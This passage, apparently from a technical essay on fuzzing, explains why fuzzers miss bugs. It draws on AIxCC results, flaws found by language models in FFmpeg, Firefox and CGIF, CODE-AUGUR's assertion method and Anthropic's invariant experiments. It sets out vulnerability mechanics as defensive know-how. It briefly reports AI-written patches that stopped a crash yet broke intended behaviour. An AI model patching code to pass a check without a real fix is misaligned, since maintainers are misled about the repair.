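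According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the seven systems together found 54 of the 70 inserted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not inserted. CyberScoop reported that six of these were in C programs and twelve in Java. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models in the final round, about $152 per successful task. In its podcast, DARPA named Team Atlanta the winner of the $4 million first prize, ahead of Trail of Bits and Theori.

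Team Atlanta's system, ATLANTIS, found 43 of the inserted flaws. It ran several fuzzers side by side, including AFL++ and libFuzzer, and had them exchange seeds. It used hybrid fuzzers for narrow conditions. Language models read the source code, described input formats, wrote small programs to generate inputs, and flagged suspicious lines. One part of the system chose half of its seeds by how many flagged lines they reached, a quarter at random from seeds that had reached at least one, and a quarter at random from the whole corpus, in case the language model had flagged the wrong code.

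Kim and colleagues break down the 118 flaw-triggering inputs that passed verification in the final:

| Source of the input | Verified inputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fuzzer | 58 | 49.2% |
| Seeds supplied with the task | 9 | 7.6% |
| Format descriptions written by a language model | 8 | 6.8% |
| Language-model agents hunting for flaws | 7 | 5.9% |
| Hybrid fuzzer | 2 | 1.7% |
| Dictionaries written by a language model | 0 | 0.0% |
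| Other parts of ATLANTIS | 34 | 28.8% |

The last row covers two more groups of tools, one for C and one for Java, which also combined several methods. The shares are approximate because some of the 118 inputs trigger the same flaw and the contest's unstable servers lost part of the logs.

Another team's spending also suggests that a system could find many of the flaws with little help from language models. 42-b3yond-6ug found 41 of the inserted flaws, two fewer than Team Atlanta, but spent $1,100 on language models, compared with Team Atlanta's $29,400. It came sixth because it repaired so few of the flaws.

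### Is the solver still worth its cost?

Two inputs out of 118 is few, especially for a team that included three of QSYM's five developers. But the count can understate the solver's contribution, because it credits only the part of the system that produced the final input. When a solver passes a check and the fuzzer then finds a crash behind it, the fuzzer gets the credit. All nine of Driller's extra crashes happened this way, so ATLANTIS's method would have credited Driller's solver with none of them. A better test would be to run the whole system without the solver and count the flaws it no longer finds.

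In a small test of this kind, Kim and colleagues fuzzed Apache Commons Imaging, a Java library for reading images, for an hour and then ran their Java solver on the resulting corpus. The solver covered about 9.5 per cent more branches. In the JPEG code, the fuzzer's inputs had kept failing a check that a table's number was within range, and the solver found a number that passed. The test used only one library, and the fuzzer might have passed some of these checks itself if it had run for a day.

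Some flaws suit a solver particularly well. For a practice round, the organisers planted a backdoor in a Java library that unpacks gzip files. The program ran the file name stored in the archive as a command, but only if the archive's time stamp was exactly 1731695077 and the file had passed several format checks. The detector reported the flaw only if the command had one particular name. A fuzzer has to meet all these conditions in the same input, whereas the solver receives them as a single list. In another case, Kim and colleagues asked the solver for the largest block of memory that a file could make a program reserve, and it produced a file that exhausted the memory. Once a coverage-guided fuzzer has reached the line that reserves the memory, a larger number adds no coverage, so the fuzzer does not favour it.

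ATLANTIS got these results by severely limiting the solver's work. A condition inside a loop can recur hundreds of thousands of times, so the system keeps only about five conditions from each place in the program. It ignores some common libraries and solves first for untried branches that lead to unvisited code. When it meets an operation it cannot model, such as some arithmetic on fractions, it uses the actual value instead of the unknown.

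Symbolic execution therefore still seems useful as an occasional aid to a fuzzer that has stopped finding new edges, especially when a check involves arithmetic or several conditions at once. The case for it was stronger in 2016, before RedQueen and CmpLog, when plain 32-bit constants like the ones in the circuit program were enough to stop AFL. A team with limited time would usually gain more from better seeds and more fuzzing, which accounted for more than half of the verified inputs in the table.

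## Why do bugs survive in code that fuzzers have run millions of times?

A magic value or a checksum hides a bug by keeping the fuzzer out of the code that contains it. Other bugs survive in code that fuzzers run constantly, because the code fails only when the program is in one particular state, with certain values in memory. Edge coverage shows that the code ran, but not which values were in memory.

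GitHub illustrates this with an invented web server that contains a line like this one:

```
size = content_length / (FRAME_SIZE * 2 - padding);
```

`FRAME_SIZE` is 2,156, and whoever sends the request chooses the padding. A padding of 4,312 makes the program divide by zero and crash. In the example, a fuzzer has run this function 1,910 times without finding the bug. The line has no branches, so the first run covers it fully, and coverage doesn't guide the fuzzer towards any particular padding. If the padding is a 16-bit number, 1,910 runs can try at most 3 per cent of the possible values.

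### A frame with 65,536 slices

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its language model Claude Mythos Preview had found a real flaw of this kind in FFmpeg. Google (2014) had already described two years of continuous fuzzing of FFmpeg, at first on about 500 processor cores and later on 2,000.

The flaw is in the decoder for H.264, a very common video format. H.264 divides each frame into macroblocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups them into slices. After decoding, a filter smooths the borders between macroblocks, and in some cases it may use a neighbouring macroblock only if both belong to the same slice. FFmpeg therefore keeps a table with the slice number of every macroblock. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, explain how this goes wrong:

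1. FFmpeg first fills the table with binary 1s. Each entry is 16 bits long, so each one now holds 65,535. This is a sentinel, a reserved value that here means "no slice owns this position".
2. FFmpeg numbers the slices with a 32-bit counter that has no upper limit, and writes those numbers into the table.
3. In a frame with 65,536 slices, one slice gets the number 65,535.
4. A macroblock in that slice checks a neighbouring position that lies outside the picture. The table entry there still holds the sentinel, the two numbers match, and the filter treats the missing neighbour as real. It then writes outside its memory.

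The sentinel dates from 2003, when the H.264 code first appeared, and a 2010 rewrite turned the mistake into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues don't rate it as critical, because an attacker can write only a few bytes, which would be hard to turn into an exploit. FFmpeg thanked Anthropic for working patches, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announces a programme for securing important software, Anthropic says automated testing tools had hit the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic does not name the tools or explain the count, and it had a new model to promote. Five million test files would be a lot of testing. But if the figure counts every execution of a line that runs once per macroblock, it represents only about 600 full-HD frames, or 20 seconds of video.

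Either way, the repetitions would not have helped much. Real videos use a few slices per frame, and Google's early seeds were media samples from public collections and FFmpeg's regression tests. If the slice numbers all stay below 100, five million runs test the line with at most 100 different values.

The fuzzers missed this flaw because they never produced the frame that triggers it. Unlike a flaw that never crashes, this one makes the program write to memory it does not own, which AddressSanitizer would have reported the first time it happened.

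### Why the feedback runs out at 128

AFL rewards some progress towards more slices because it records roughly how often each edge runs. The explanation below of why that is not enough is inferred from AFL's published rules, not from an experiment on this flaw.

AFL uses a one-byte counter for how many times each edge runs, and the counter wraps to 0 after 255. If an edge runs once per slice, AFL can therefore record too low a range for an input with more than 255 slices.

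| Slices in the frame | Counter after the run | Range AFL records |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4–7 |
| 100 | 100 | 32–127 |
| 200 | 200 | 128 or more |
| 300 | 44 | 32–127 |
| 65,536 | 0 | None, as if the edge had not run |

A fuzzer that starts with a four-slice frame can climb to 128 slices, one range at a time, which is about one five-hundredth of the distance. By then it has recorded all eight ranges, so adding more slices can't produce a new one. AFL++ counters skip 0, which changes the last two rows slightly but doesn't add a ninth range. LLVM, whose compiler libFuzzer relies on, has documented counters with the same eight ranges.

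AFL can copy blocks of a file, so a single run might add many slices at once. But if this took a frame from 200 slices to 400, AFL would discard the result unless something else about the run was new. AFL's preference for small, fast seeds also works against large frames, as does trimming, which could cut a frame of 250 slices to about 128 without changing the recorded coverage.

Input size is another obstacle. According to GitHub, AFL limits inputs to 1 MB, which leaves 16 bytes for each of 65,536 slices, enough for only the smallest slices. FFmpeg's own fuzzing harness includes an example command that limits inputs to 100,000 bytes, or about one and a half bytes per slice, which is shorter than any H.264 slice. A tester could raise these limits, but every run would take longer.

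Time limits can also make fuzzers miss bugs. In a valid frame each slice has at least one macroblock, so a frame with 65,536 slices has at least 16.8 million pixels, about eight times full HD. GitHub puts typical limits at 1 to 10 milliseconds per run, and decoding such a frame would probably take longer.

GitHub gives two more extreme cases. Triggering an integer overflow in libxml2, a library that reads XML files, requires an input of more than 2 GB. In Poppler, which displays PDF files, a 32-bit counter records how many parts of the program are using an object. If an attacker increases the counter about 4.3 billion times, it returns to zero, and the program may free the object while still using it. The demonstration took 12 hours to run.

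### Finding the flaw by reading the code

Unlike a fuzzer, Carlini and colleagues' model read the source code, guessed where a bug might be and ran the program to test the guess. A reader who considers the 16-bit table, the unlimited counter and the sentinel together can work out how many slices trigger the bug without decoding any video. Several hundred runs over FFmpeg's code cost roughly $10,000 and also found several other important vulnerabilities.

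Others have since tried their own tools on the same flaw, with mixed results. In *Detecting a 21-Year-Old FFmpeg Vulnerability Using LLM-Augmented Datalog Analysis* (2026), Sanjay Rawat, who publishes as tosanjay, built a system in which a language model turns source code into a list of facts, such as each variable's type and where the code increases it. Logical rules then search the facts for dangerous combinations. The rules flagged a different counter in the same decoder, and the language model connected the slice counter to the 16-bit table by reading the surrounding code. In the version he analysed, the decoder checked for too many slices, printed an error message and carried on decoding.

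tosanjay's tool had an advantage because Anthropic had already published the flaw and he had asked the tool to look for unbounded counters and mismatched integer types. In a second experiment, he used only the compiled program. The first attempt missed the connection. After he refined the rules, the tool reported the collision but marked it "plausible-unverified". He writes that several other teams, which he doesn't name, rediscovered the flaw with their own tools.

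Reading the code doesn't guarantee finding a flaw either. For *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Vidoc Security gave two public models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, three attempts each at finding this flaw. Both pointed to the right general area of the code but neither identified the flaw, though both found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system in all three attempts. Vidoc reported this failure even though it sells AI-based security tools and argues that public models can do much the same work as Anthropic's.

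### Too many rows, and a picture that will not shrink

A flaw in Firefox also involves a 16-bit number, but input size can't explain why fuzzers missed it. On a web page, the `rowspan` attribute sets how many rows a table cell covers, and Firefox caps it to fit in 16 bits. A value of 0 makes the cell extend to the end of its section of the table, so the browser has to count the rows itself. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes an "extremely small" test case that adds more than 65,535 rows to a table with such a cell. The count bypasses the cap and overflows the 16-bit field.

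Presumably a short script adds the rows in a loop. The fuzzer would need to combine `rowspan=0` with a very large loop, but once the row-adding code has run 128 times, a signal like AFL's doesn't count further runs as new coverage. Mozilla writes that fuzzers missed the bug for years but doesn't say which fuzzers, so this explanation is also an inference.

The flaw in CGIF, a library that writes GIF images, depends on the content of the picture rather than on a very large count. GIF uses LZW compression, which builds a table of pixel sequences that have already appeared and replaces each repeated sequence with a single code. CGIF's buffer was large enough only if the compressed data took up no more space than the original. The table has a fixed size, and when it is full, LZW adds a "clear" code to the output and starts a new table. If the picture had so little repetition that LZW saved almost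 nothing, these added codes made the output longer than the input, and CGIF wrote past the end of its buffer.

In a February 2026 post about Claude Opus 4.6, which found the flaw, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues claim that the flaw could survive even if tests covered every line and branch of CGIF. This is plausible because the bug requires a full table and poor compression in the same picture, and two pictures that don't trigger it could together cover every branch. A large, repetitive picture fills the table and runs the lines that write the clear code, but it compresses well and causes no overflow. A small picture without repetition runs the rest of the code but never fills the table. The post doesn't report a fuzzing test of CGIF, so although it shows that full coverage could not rule out the bug, it doesn't show that a fuzzer would have missed it.

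### What coverage says about bugs

Some bugs that survive years of fuzzing are in code that the fuzzers never ran. GitHub describes three projects that still contained serious vulnerabilities after years in OSS-Fuzz. In each case, the simplest explanation is that the fuzzers hardly tested the relevant code.

GStreamer, which plays media files on many Linux desktops, had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. It had two active fuzzers, compared with OpenSSL's 139, and they covered around 19 per cent of its code. Poppler's coverage was much better, at about 60 per cent, but OSS-Fuzz did not measure coverage in several libraries that Poppler relies on. OSS-Fuzz left out DjVuLibre entirely, a library for scanned documents that Ubuntu's document viewer installs by default. A flaw in DjVuLibre let an attacker take over a computer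 if the user opened a malicious file. In Exiv2, which reads and writes the descriptive data in photographs, people had paid more attention to the code that reads the data than to the code that writes it.

A fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never runs, so low coverage is a clear warning. High coverage is harder to interpret. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (2022), Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs for 23 hours each. Coverage correlated very strongly with the number of bugs found, but the fuzzers' ranking by coverage did not agree strongly with their ranking by bugs found. The fuzzer that covered the most code was not necessarily the best at finding bugs.

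These two results are compatible. Coverage can distinguish a fuzzer that barely gets past the file header from one that reaches most of the program, but still be useless for choosing between two good fuzzers whose coverage differs by a few per cent. Fioraldi and colleagues' tests of hit counts fit this pattern. Recording hit counts raised AFL's coverage score slightly but lowered its bug score by much more, although the two scores came from different sets of programs.

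A GitHub researcher first aims for more than 90 per cent edge coverage. He waits until then to switch on the sanitizers and change what the fuzzer counts as new.

### Richer signals and what they cost

One option is to record how the program got to an edge. In GitHub's example, a program passes data through a series of plug-ins that all change the same variables. If a central loop calls the plug-ins, every order uses the same edges, even though different orders can leave the program in different states. AFL++ can combine each edge with the chain of function calls that led to it, or with the last few locations the program visited.

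This multiplies the number of things to record. If a program calls a routine with ten edges from 50 places, the fuzzer has up to 500 combinations of call site and edge to find instead of ten edges. GitHub considers anything above 60 per cent a very good result for this kind of coverage.

Value coverage goes further and rewards the fuzzer for new values of a variable. GitHub's researcher adds artificial branches to the program so that different ranges of a number lead to different edges. In the web server example, suppose each range is 256 numbers wide. The fuzzer saves an input whenever the padding falls into a new range, and eventually it saves one with padding between 4,096 and 4,351. Only the last byte is then wrong, and a random replacement for that byte has a one in 256 chance of causing the crash.

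However, a 32-bit number has about 16.8 million ranges of 256 values, and the fuzzer might save a seed for each. Wider ranges produce fewer seeds but give the fuzzer less guidance. GitHub therefore recommends value coverage only for a few "strategic" variables, which take experience to choose. These are variables that the input controls directly and that the program uses in critical operations.

Existing tools offer more lightweight versions. CmpLog doesn't help with the division bug because the program never compares the padding with anything. LibFuzzer can record the values used in divisions, which would work here, but users can limit the recording only to particular files or functions, not to a single variable.

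In principle, libFuzzer might even have found the FFmpeg flaw, because it rewards each new number of differing bits in a comparison. The H.264 filter compares slice numbers with 65,535, which is sixteen 1s in binary. The number 127 matches seven of those bits, 255 matches eight and 511 matches nine, so each doubling of the slices would bring a reward, and nine doublings lead from 127 to 65,535. This is an inference too, and the fuzzer would still need much larger inputs and longer runs than usual.

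A person can also tell the fuzzer directly which values matter. Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, some of whom had worked on RedQueen, built a tool for this called IJON, which they described in a 2020 paper. One of their examples is a small maze game that reads its moves from the input. AFL soon covers the code for moving up, down, left and right, and from then on every position in the maze looks the same. If the tester adds one line that reports the player's coordinates to the fuzzer, each new position counts as new coverage, and the fuzzer can work its way to the exit. Another kind of annotation asks the fuzzer to make a value as large as possible. With annotations like these, a fuzzer could play through levels of *Super Mario Bros.*

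The same kind of annotation would work for FFmpeg, where one line could make the fuzzer keep the frame with the most slices. But somebody would first have to suspect the slice counter, and that person might find the flaw faster by checking the size of the table entries.

Data-flow coverage needs no such hint. It records which line last set a value before another line used it, so it can distinguish two runs that take the same edges with data from different places. It probably would not have exposed the FFmpeg flaw, though, because macroblocks at the edge of any ordinary frame already compare their slice number with an entry that still holds the sentinel. The frame that triggers the flaw has a new slice number but uses no new combination of lines.

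All these signals give the fuzzer more reasons to save inputs, which enlarges the corpus and leaves less time for each seed. If the corpus grows from 5,000 seeds to 50,000 and only one of them can lead to a certain bug, a fuzzer that picks seeds evenly will try that one a tenth as often. Even hit counts, a small addition to edge coverage, seem to have made AFL miss some bugs this way.

Recording more also slows every run. Herrera, Payer and Hosking measured this in *DatAFLow* (2023), which describes a fuzzer guided by a lightweight form of data-flow coverage. The fuzzer made so many fewer runs in the same time that it generally covered less code and found fewer bugs than fuzzers guided by edge coverage. It did find some bugs that AFL++ missed, because it could detect program states that edge coverage does not distinguish.

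## Why can a fuzzer not see a logic flaw?

A fuzzer can trigger a logic flaw thousands of times and discard the input each time, because the program breaks one of its own rules and then keeps running normally. In contrast, the fuzzers that missed FFmpeg's slice flaw never produced the frame that triggers it.

Take this routine from an imaginary document server:

```
read_document(user, number):
  if user is not logged in:
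    reject
  return documents[number]
```

The routine checks who the user is, but not whether the user may read this document. Suppose the server holds 1,000 documents and Alice owns ten. A fuzzer logged in as Alice keeps changing the document number. On average, 99 of every 100 valid numbers it tries return somebody else's document. The oracle reports nothing because the server sent a normal reply, just as the bank's machines in Anderson and Needham's example paid out normally to the wrong person.

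Coverage doesn't help either. A request for Alice's own document follows the same edges as a request for anyone else's, so AFL discards the second one. Two requests, one from a logged-in user and one from someone who isn't, run every line of the routine. But the mistake is a line the programmer left out, which a coverage report can't show.

Deciding whether the result of a run is right is what software testers call the oracle problem. An illegal memory access is a mistake in any program, so one sanitizer works for all programs. There is no equivalent rule for documents. Even "users may read only their own documents" would often be wrong, because some servers have public documents, shared folders and administrators who may read everything. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules, or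 invariants, that govern how software should work, and a tool cannot check a run against a rule that is only implicit.

Heartbleed was a borderline case because it broke an unwritten rule about private data but also made an illegal read that a sanitizer could catch.

### What share of flaws is this?

In 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported 14,090 confirmed vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects. Its system, NOVA, had used several language models to read the projects' code over two months. According to Unit 42's *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst*, 557 of the vulnerabilities, or 4.0 per cent, were memory and calculation errors. Adding flaws that let an attacker exhaust a program's resources or shut it down brings the "fuzzing-friendly" categories to 1,121, or 8.0 per cent. The other 92 per cent include missing permission checks and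 path traversal, in which a request such as `../../secrets` reaches files outside the folder the program is supposed to serve.

Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such flaws, and the article promotes its products. According to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs*, the company had not named a single affected project, published a CVE identifier or said when it told the maintainers about any of the flaws, so outsiders can't check the total. NOVA did replay its findings in a clean environment, which is strong evidence when the flaw is a crash. For a missing permission check, a replay shows only that Alice received the document, and someone still has to establish that she shouldn't have.

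The 8 per cent also depends on the choice of projects. Of the 3,915 projects, 3,833 are in Go, JavaScript or TypeScript, where memory errors are rare, and only 39 are in C or C++. Those 39 produced 1,925 findings. Even if these included all 1,121 fuzzing-friendly findings, about 42 per cent would still be of other kinds. So the figure probably exaggerates how rare memory errors are in the software people usually fuzz, but that software seems to have plenty of other flaws too.

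Some of the 92 per cent are within a fuzzer's reach. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the detector for the gzip backdoor reported a run if the program launched a command with a particular name. A similar detector could report any attempt to open a file outside a permitted folder. Such rules fit many programs, so testers can reuse them. Permission checks are harder to test because each application has its own rules about who may do what.

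### Comparing two answers

A tester who doesn't know the correct output can instead compare the outputs of two programs that should behave the same way, as KLEE's developers did with Coreutils and BusyBox. This is called differential testing.

The two answers can also come from two modes of one program. A JavaScript engine, the part of a browser that runs the code in web pages, starts by interpreting a script line by line. If a function runs often, the engine compiles it into much faster machine code, leaving out checks that its analysis found unnecessary. For example, if the compiler calculates that a position in an array is always below ten, it may drop the check that the position is inside the array. If the calculation is wrong for some rare value, an attacker may be able to read or write outside the array.

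A fuzzer could trigger the miscalculation with a value that stays inside the array. Nothing would crash, but the compiled function might return 7 where the interpreter returns 8. *Jit-Picking*, a 2022 paper by Bernhard, Scharnowski and colleagues, uses such differences to detect bugs. Its fuzzer runs each script with and without the compiler and compares the values of variables during execution. The paper reports 32 previously unknown bugs.

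A tool of this kind reads those variables by adding instructions to the script, which can stop the compiler from making the optimisation that contains the bug. *Dumpling* (2025), by Wachter, Gremminger and colleagues, modifies the engine rather than the script. It records the function's state at many points, even in the middle of compiled code, and compares it with the state the interpreter reaches. Dumpling found eight new bugs in V8, the engine in Google's Chrome.

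Two correct runs can also differ, for instance if the script uses the time or a random number, so the tester has to make these the same in both modes. The larger limit is that both versions may contain the same mistake. If the document server had a fast mode and a slow mode, both would give Alice the wrong document and the comparison would find nothing.

### Stating a property

The tester can instead state a property that should be true of every run. In property-based testing, the tester also describes the range of possible inputs, and the framework generates inputs in search of a counterexample. A typical property is that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original file. This doesn't specify what the compressed file should look like, so the tester can state it without knowing how the compression works.

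For the document server, the property might be that a reply contains a document only if the user owns it. The test would create the documents itself, so it would have a record of their owners. The flaw is easy to trigger, so a fuzzer with this property as its oracle would find it on almost its first valid request.

Writing properties takes time, and programmers often don't do it. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to read a Python module and its documentation, infer properties, and write and run the tests. The model reported hundreds of potential bugs in popular packages such as NumPy and Pandas. If an inferred property is wrong, a counterexample to it is a false alarm. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, says people carefully reviewed each bug before reporting it, a more laborious process than the company would use for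 its own code.

### Thirteen channels in a four-byte buffer

A violation of a whole-program property doesn't show where the program went wrong. An assertion is a condition at a particular point in the code, and the program stops if the condition is false there. This turns a wrong value into a crash, even if the value would otherwise have done no visible harm until much later.

Luo, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *CODE-AUGUR*, give an example from the AI Cyber Challenge. It concerns Little CMS, a widely used library that converts colours between devices. To read a pixel, the library uses a pixel format, which describes how the bytes are packed, and a colour space, such as RGB or grey. Each implies a number of channels, three for RGB and one for grey, and the two numbers have to agree. The flaw lets them differ:

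1. An attacker supplies a colour profile, a file that describes a device's colours. It declares a colour space with 13 channels, and the calling program copies that number into the pixel format. The program also sets the format's colour type to `PT_ANY`, a wildcard.
2. Other fields in the profile make the library choose a colour space with one channel for the conversion.
3. The library checks that the format suits the colour space by comparing their colour types. The wildcard matches anything, so the check succeeds without comparing 13 with 1.
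4. A second check does compare channel counts, but it compares the colour space with the library's internal conversion steps and ignores the pixel format.
5. The library stores both numbers as ordinary integers. No memory error has occurred.
6. In a later call, a loop that unpacks a pixel runs 13 times over a buffer of four bytes and reads past its end.

AddressSanitizer reports the illegal read in step 6, so this flaw is not invisible to a fuzzer. But the fuzzer has to get a half-valid profile through every check and into the unpacking code in one input, and it gets no reward for the mismatch in step 5. Luo and colleagues' remedy is one line between the checks in steps 3 and 4:

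```
assert(fmt.channels == cs.channels);
```

Now the program stops at the mismatch. The fuzzer no longer needs an input that also survives the later steps.

CODE-AUGUR gets these assertions from a language model that audits the code. When the model labels a piece of code secure, it must also write down the condition that this label depends on. In the Little CMS example, the model wrongly concludes from the first check that the channel counts must agree, and labels the code secure. CODE-AUGUR inserts that conclusion as an assertion, and libFuzzer searches for an input that violates it. If libFuzzer finds one, the model examines the input to determine whether the code has a real flaw or the assertion was too strict, in which case the model corrects the assertion. The method can therefore find a flaw that the model missed, provided the model wrote down its wrong assumption.

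CODE-AUGUR also rewards the fuzzer for getting close to breaking an assertion. In gpsd, a program that reads data from GPS receivers, the model inferred that the number of visible satellites should never exceed 184, the size of the array that stores them. More than ten drivers copied this number straight from incoming packets. For each assertion in C code, CODE-AUGUR adds 16 counters that libFuzzer treats like coverage. One shows whether a run reached the assertion, one shows whether it broke the assertion, and the other 14 show roughly how close it came to breaking it. A packet with a count of 180 satellites is closer to the limit than one with a count of 100, so the fuzzer can save it as progress even though both take the same edges. This automates the annotations that a person writes for IJON.

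CODE-AUGUR does not change libFuzzer's algorithm, and the fuzzer still saves inputs that increase coverage and reports ordinary crashes. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, a commentary on the work, therefore overstates the change a little when it describes the fuzzer's objective as "inverted", from finding crashes to violating an assertion.

### Did the assertions find more bugs?

Luo and colleagues compared CODE-AUGUR with ATLANTIS and with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. One set of tests had 39 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge. The other had 24 flaws that had become public between February and April 2026, in projects that OSS-Fuzz tests continuously. Each system had four hours and up to $100 of model use per task. These are the results with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6:

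| System | Contest flaws found | Other bugs found | Recent flaws found | Other bugs found | Average cost per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODE-AUGUR | 33 of 39 | 26 | 8 of 24 | 50 | $45 |
| ATLANTIS | 25 of 39 | 11 | 9 of 22 | 20 | $74 |
| Claude Code | 32 of 39 | 12 | 10 of 24 | 26 | $16 |

CODE-AUGUR found the most bugs overall, but its lead over Claude Code comes entirely from bugs that were on neither list. It found slightly fewer of the recent flaws than Claude Code did. It also cost nearly three times as much per audit, so part of the lead may come from doing more work. Of the 50 unlisted bugs it found in the second set, 37 came from four versions of gpsd. The paper removes duplicates by comparing where the program failed, but if it did so separately for each version, one bug could be counted up to four times.

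Of the 117 bugs in the paper's table, CODE-AUGUR found 45 through broken assertions, 54 through the model's reading of the code and 18 through ordinary crashes during fuzzing. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, assertions contributed less, apparently because the model had trouble staying on the long task of setting and refining them.

The benchmark counted only inputs that crashed the program, so it doesn't measure how well the method finds pure logic flaws. In a separate search of real projects, Luo and colleagues did not require a crash and found 22 new vulnerabilities, 16 of which maintainers had fixed or confirmed. Two were in chisel, a tool for tunnelling network connections, which uses a list of patterns to decide where each user may connect. In one, a pattern could match just part of an address, so a rule allowing port 80 could also allow port 8080. In the other, chisel did not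 check the destination of channels that a user opened after the initial handshake. In both cases the connection succeeds without a crash, as the request for the wrong document did.

### Old bugs, with and without the rule

Anthropic's experiment, published in December 2026, comes closest to measuring how much the missing rule matters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes the set-up. The researchers took 21 logic bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026: nine in the database SQLite, eight in the PNG image library image-png, and four in the compression tools zstd and Brotli. They gave the model Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before each fix and tried four methods. In half the trials they also gave it the invariant.

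| Method | Bugs found without the invariant | Bugs found with it |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by a model that can run tests | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proofs that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution driven by a model | 0 | 2 confirmed by the engine |
| Fuzzing assisted by a model | 0 | 1 |

In the symbolic execution trial with the invariant, the model found 13 bugs by reading the code, but the symbolic engine confirmed only two of them.

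The invariant nearly doubled the score for code review and more than doubled it for proofs, but it barely helped fuzzing. An invariant lets a fuzzer recognise a failure, but the fuzzer still has to produce an input that causes one. It almost never did for these bugs, whereas nearly any request would trigger the failure in the document server. The invariant probably also helped the model find the bug, which it couldn't do for a fuzzer, because a reader who knows the broken rule can go straight to the code that should enforce it. Someone auditing new software has no such hint, so the scores of 20 and 21 show what a model can do once someone has told it which rule to check.

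The scoring used differential testing, which counted a bug as found if a submitted input gave different results in the repaired and unrepaired programs. A tester looking for unknown bugs has no repaired program to compare with. The researchers assumed that a successful input meant the model had understood which rule was broken, but they let it submit up to 1,000 inputs per run and scored them only afterwards, so some successes could be luck. Each method also had three attempts per bug, and one success was enough.

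The models' training data might also have included descriptions of the bugs. To test this, the researchers asked each of nine models about all 21 bugs without showing it the code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 recalled none. Claude Opus 5 and later models each recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed up to 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed after that. Claude Sonnet 5 recalled three, but this is little evidence that it had seen them in training, because it claimed to remember invented bugs about as often.

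Nine of the 21 bugs went unrecognised by every model. Reviewing the code without the invariant, Sonnet 4.5 found none of these nine, Opus 4.5 found one and Claude Mythos 5.2 found five. Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the full 21, including ten of the 12 that at least one model had recognised. Memory may well have raised its score, but can't easily explain the five unrecognised bugs it found. The test doesn't rule out contamination completely, because a model that fails to recall a bug when asked might still have learned something useful from a description of it.

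The same methods also found new flaws. Code review found one in Caliptra, a security component for chips, that could let the chip run firmware it had not verified. Informal proofs found more than 100 bugs in the part of Linux that checks whether small programs called eBPF programs are safe to run in the kernel. The rule is unusually easy to guess in both cases. A firmware check, for example, exists to keep out unverified firmware. Anthropic's researchers say forming a hypothesis from the source code alone is still a challenge.

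### Where the rule comes from

Someone has to specify what the program should do, because neither random changes nor the record of which edges a run took contains information about who owns a document. Without that specification, running the fuzzer for another year would only return more documents to users who should not have them, and the fuzzer would not report any of these as errors.

A language model can often draft the statement, because code contains clues to what its programmers intended. If the routine that deletes a document checks who owns it but the routine that reads it does not, the programmer probably forgot the check, though everyone may be meant to read every document. Luo and colleagues settled such questions about their 22 findings by reading the code themselves and judging whether each behaviour violated the developers' intent.

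The rule itself can also be wrong. The limit of 184 satellites in gpsd exposed a group of related memory errors, which the developers fixed over four months. Then a receiver legitimately reported more than 184 satellites, and the developers raised the limit to 230.

The same gap affects repairs. If the only test of a patch is that the crash has stopped, a programmer or a model can pass it by blocking one route to the flaw. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports a Northwestern University study of 112 security bugs, in which the newest of three Claude models stopped the crash about 90 per cent of the time but passed the tests maintainers wrote for the real repair only about 61 per cent of the time. One patch for a PHP bug made the program report an error whenever the inputs looked unusual. It stopped the crash and passed PHP's existing tests, but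 it broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle, and only the maintainers' new test detected this.

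## When a fuzzer stops finding bugs, how safe is the program?

In most fuzzing campaigns, new crashes eventually become rare and then stop, even though the fuzzer is still running at full speed. Developers then have to decide how much confidence to place in the program. They can use statistics to estimate fairly precisely how likely the fuzzer's next input is to reveal something new. It is harder to judge whether the program is safe from attackers, because attackers don't choose their inputs at random.

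### Counting what turned up only once

The basic method comes from wartime codebreaking. German naval operators picked a three-letter group from a book as part of the key for each Enigma message, and they picked some groups more often than others. Alan Turing wanted to estimate how likely the next message was to use a group that the codebreakers had not yet met. He and his assistant I. J. Good worked it out from the groups that had turned up exactly once:

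chance that the next one is new ≈ groups seen exactly once / messages so far

The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of an online textbook, tries this on simulated messages that each use a group from a book of 17,576. After 2,000 messages, 1,009 groups had turned up, 802 of them only once. The estimated chance that the next message uses a new group is 802 / 2,000, or 0.401. In a check on another 1,000 messages, 412 used a group not among the 1,009.

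We can estimate how often the next message will use a new group by counting the groups that appeared only once. Suppose one of the 2,000 messages had arrived last. Its group would have been new at that point only if none of the other 1,999 messages used it, which is true of exactly those 802 messages. So 40.1 per cent of the messages would have used a new group if they had arrived last, and the next message should do so about as often.

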